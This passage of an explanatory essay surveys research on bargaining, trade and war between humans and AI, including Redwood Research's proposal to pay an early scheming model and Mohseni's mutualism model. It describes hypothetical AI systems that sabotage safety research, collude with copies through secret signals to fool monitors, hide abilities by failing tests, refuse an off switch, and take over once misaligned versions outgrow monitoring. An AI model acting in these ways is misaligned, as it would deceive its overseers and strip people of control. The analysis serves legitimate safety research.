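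Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general idea, but neither side in those conflicts could copy itself overnight or expect to do without the other soon. For similar reasons, Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private.

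Lasting trade also requires people to have something the AI will pay for. Salib and Goldstein rely here on comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 to do her taxes even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to look after its servers and save its computing power for something it valued more. But Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take the energy people were using and let them starve. Their proposal also would not restrain an AI so powerful that it could win without risk.

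### Three causes of war

Legal rights would not remove every reason to fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's account of failed bargaining to people and AI. If each side has an even chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of all resources, each can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better under any settlement that gives each more than 40%. Goldstein argues that three problems could prevent such a settlement.

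The first is poor information. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56% from fighting, and no settlement can give both that much. Goldstein argues that such disagreements are likely because test scores don't translate into chances of victory and nobody has fought a war of this kind before. An AI and a government may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and people who are used to obedient machines may be overconfident.

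Power shifts cause the same commitment problem between people and AI as between states, and people are the declining party. Goldstein expects AI capabilities to grow with data and computing power, perhaps in sudden jumps, and to grow faster once AI systems improve themselves. Some bargains would also shift power directly. An AI that accepts an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, as would people who let an AI improve itself. A compromise would reduce the shift but not remove it.

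Goldstein's third problem is a shortage of focal points. Human enemies have used these to limit their wars, for example by stopping at a coastline, sparing cities or holding back nuclear weapons. An AI may have no territory, cities or civilians, so fewer limits would apply equally to both sides. Conventions about who yields face a similar difficulty, because a rule such as "whoever holds the territory decides" is no use if only one party can ever hold territory.

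To address these causes, Goldstein says people should measure AI capabilities better and cap their growth. They should also design AI systems that analyse information similarly to people and have more in common with them, which might even mean giving the systems territory. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, either as citizens of existing countries or in a democratic state of their own.

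Better measurement and limits on growth seem the most practical, since governments may want them for other reasons. Territory could provide a focal point, but it would also give an AI a safe place to become stronger. Voting rights would be hard to reconcile with a system that can make a million copies of itself. In his work with Salib, Goldstein takes no firm position on political rights.

### Paying an early AI for its help

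People might find it easier to reach a deal with an AI that is too weak to take control. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a fictional model in 2028 that secretly has its own goals. The model does most of a company's software engineering and occasionally sabotages the company's safety research. It has almost no chance of taking control, and more capable models will soon replace it.

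Redwood Research proposes offering such a model money. A foundation would hold the money and spend it on whatever the model wanted, as long as this did no harm. In return, the model would reveal that it was misaligned and in what way, stop its sabotage and report security flaws. It would also disclose any secret signals it used to cooperate with other copies when the company set them to monitor each other. The main aim is to learn enough to stop a later, more dangerous model.

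Suppose control of the future would be worth 100 to the model, and it has a 1% chance of getting it. Refusing the deal is worth 1. An offer worth 5 is better even if the model thinks there is only a 40% chance that people will honor it, because its expected value is 2. A later model with a 30% chance of taking control would need an offer worth more than 75 at the same level of trust. The model could also refuse in the hope that a misaligned successor would take over and reward it. Redwood Research considers this a poor bet, because the successor might have different goals and the two could not agree on terms beforehand.

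The company would have a reason not to pay, because by the time payment was due, the model would already have helped and might no longer be running. The foundation is meant to solve this problem. Its trustees would have a duty to represent the model's interests, backed by law as far as possible, so the model would have to trust them more than it trusts the company. Companies could also build a record by making smaller deals and paying at once. But researchers sometimes train models to believe invented facts, and a model that knew this might suspect that the foundation was invented too. Negotiating is also risky for the model, because admitting to hidden goals could lead the company to retrain it. Redwood Research thinks companies should promise compensation for this.

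The company can check some kinds of help immediately, such as a report of a security flaw, but it can't easily tell whether the model has stopped sabotaging research. Redwood Research would therefore keep most of the money invested until people had better tools for examining what the model had done. The delay gives the model a stake in people remaining in control, but the model must also rely on people who will decide on its payment years later. A model might also claim to have hidden goals in order to be paid, so the company would probably pay only models that really had been scheming and were able to help.

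### When the AI no longer needs people

Trade and legal rights protect people only while the AI would lose something if cooperation ended. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, argues that a much more capable AI would have little to lose. The argument has four premises:

1. Mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, lasts only while people are better off than they were before AI.
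2. People are better off only if they have enough leverage over the AI or the AI is sufficiently aligned with them.
3. As AI becomes more capable, people lose that leverage.
4. AI stays sufficiently aligned only while misaligned versions reliably suffer some penalty.

If the first three are true, trade cannot replace alignment in the long run. If the fourth is also true, the relationship eventually depends on penalising misaligned versions.

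A peaceful agreement can leave people worse off than they were before AI if their disagreement point, meaning what they would have if negotiations failed, is lower than what they had before. Suppose people had 10 before AI but would have only 4 if negotiations failed, because the AI could outbid them for land and energy. They would accept an offer of 5. Both sides would prefer this agreement to failure, but people would have half of what they started with. Salib and Goldstein ask whether peace is better than war, while Mohseni asks whether peace leaves people better off than they were before AI.

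Mohseni's model gives a limit on what an AI with no concern for people would leave them. Let x be the share of resources people need to be as well off as before, and θ the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without their help. If negotiations failed, people could destroy a fraction γ of what the AI could produce at full strength. The AI will leave people enough only if

x < 1 − θ + γ.

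Suppose people need 20% of resources. If the AI would keep 40% of its productivity without them and they cannot hurt it, it will give up as much as 60% for their help. If it would keep 90%, it will give up at most 10%, which is less than people need. A threat to destroy 15% of its output would raise the limit to 25%. But an AI that gave up 20% under this threat would be yielding to coercion, because it would be worse off than with no people at all. The threat would also weaken if the AI's output grew tenfold and people could do no more damage than before. They could then destroy only 1.5% of its output, and the limit would fall to 11.5%.

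Comparative advantage is only a partial answer. Mohseni accepts that people may keep adding something to what an AI can produce, but they have to add more than it takes to maintain their standard of living. If they added 5% in this example, the AI might still prefer trade to war, but people would be poorer than before AI. So trade could still prevent war, as Salib and Goldstein hope, even if Mohseni is right.

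Once people have no leverage, their position depends on how much the AI cares about them. In Mohseni's model, the AI gives a weight α to people's welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. If leaving people enough resources would set back the AI's goal nine times as much as it would add to their welfare, the AI will do so only when α is above 90%. If the ratio were 99 to 1, α would have to be above 99%. These percentages depend on how one measures welfare and progress toward the AI's goal, but if the AI's use for resources grows without limit, the required α approaches 100%.

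The fourth premise is about competition between versions of an AI. If aligned versions leave 20% of their resources to people and misaligned ones leave nothing, the misaligned ones can grow faster. Suppose monitors catch half of the misaligned versions and confiscate 30% of their resources. The average penalty is 15%, which is less than the 20% that aligned versions give up, so misaligned versions still grow faster. If the monitors catch 80%, the average penalty is 24% and misaligned versions die out. But if the monitors are drawn from the same population of AI systems, they become less reliable as misalignment spreads. In this example, misaligned versions take over once they make up more than about 17% of the population.

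Mohseni derives the second and fourth premises from the model but assumes the third. The third would be false if new kinds of work kept making people useful to AI, or if the damage people could do grew as fast as AI's output. Near-perfect alignment would be unnecessary if the AI's goals were easy to satisfy, or if technology let people live well on fewer and fewer resources. An AI that no longer needed people might also leave them alone, which would end mutualism but leave people no worse off than before. The fourth premise depends on whether versions that keep more resources spread faster, and developers could prevent that by choosing which models to copy.

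These are substantial conditions, and nobody knows how long people will keep their leverage. Still, the argument shows that a law passed today cannot guarantee good terms later, even if trade is valuable now. Mohseni therefore recommends finding ways to bind AI to future terms while people can still halt its development. But people should not halt an AI merely because it is capable, since even an aligned AI might then hide its abilities by failing tests, which would make Goldstein's remedy of better measurement less useful.

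### More than two parties

Salib and Goldstein's first model has only two players and one round, while a real conflict would involve many companies, governments and AI systems over a long period. Their trading model addresses the second limitation because it relies on repeated rounds. They defend using two players by noting that theorists often treat a whole country as one player. They also argue that millions of copies of an AI would act as one if they had the same goals and could coordinate, and that the first such system might discourage investment in others.

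It is harder to treat people as one player. A company gets most of the benefit from shutting down a misaligned AI, while everyone shares the risk that it will fight back. The company might therefore attack the AI even when people as a whole would do better to trade with it.

Mohseni's results for several parties show that competition can help or hurt people. When several AI systems compete for people's help, they offer more, but never more than that help is worth to them. If several groups of people can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that controlled something AI could not get elsewhere, such as advanced chips, could therefore remain well off long after everyone else had lost their leverage. Everyone else would then depend on how that group chose to treat them.
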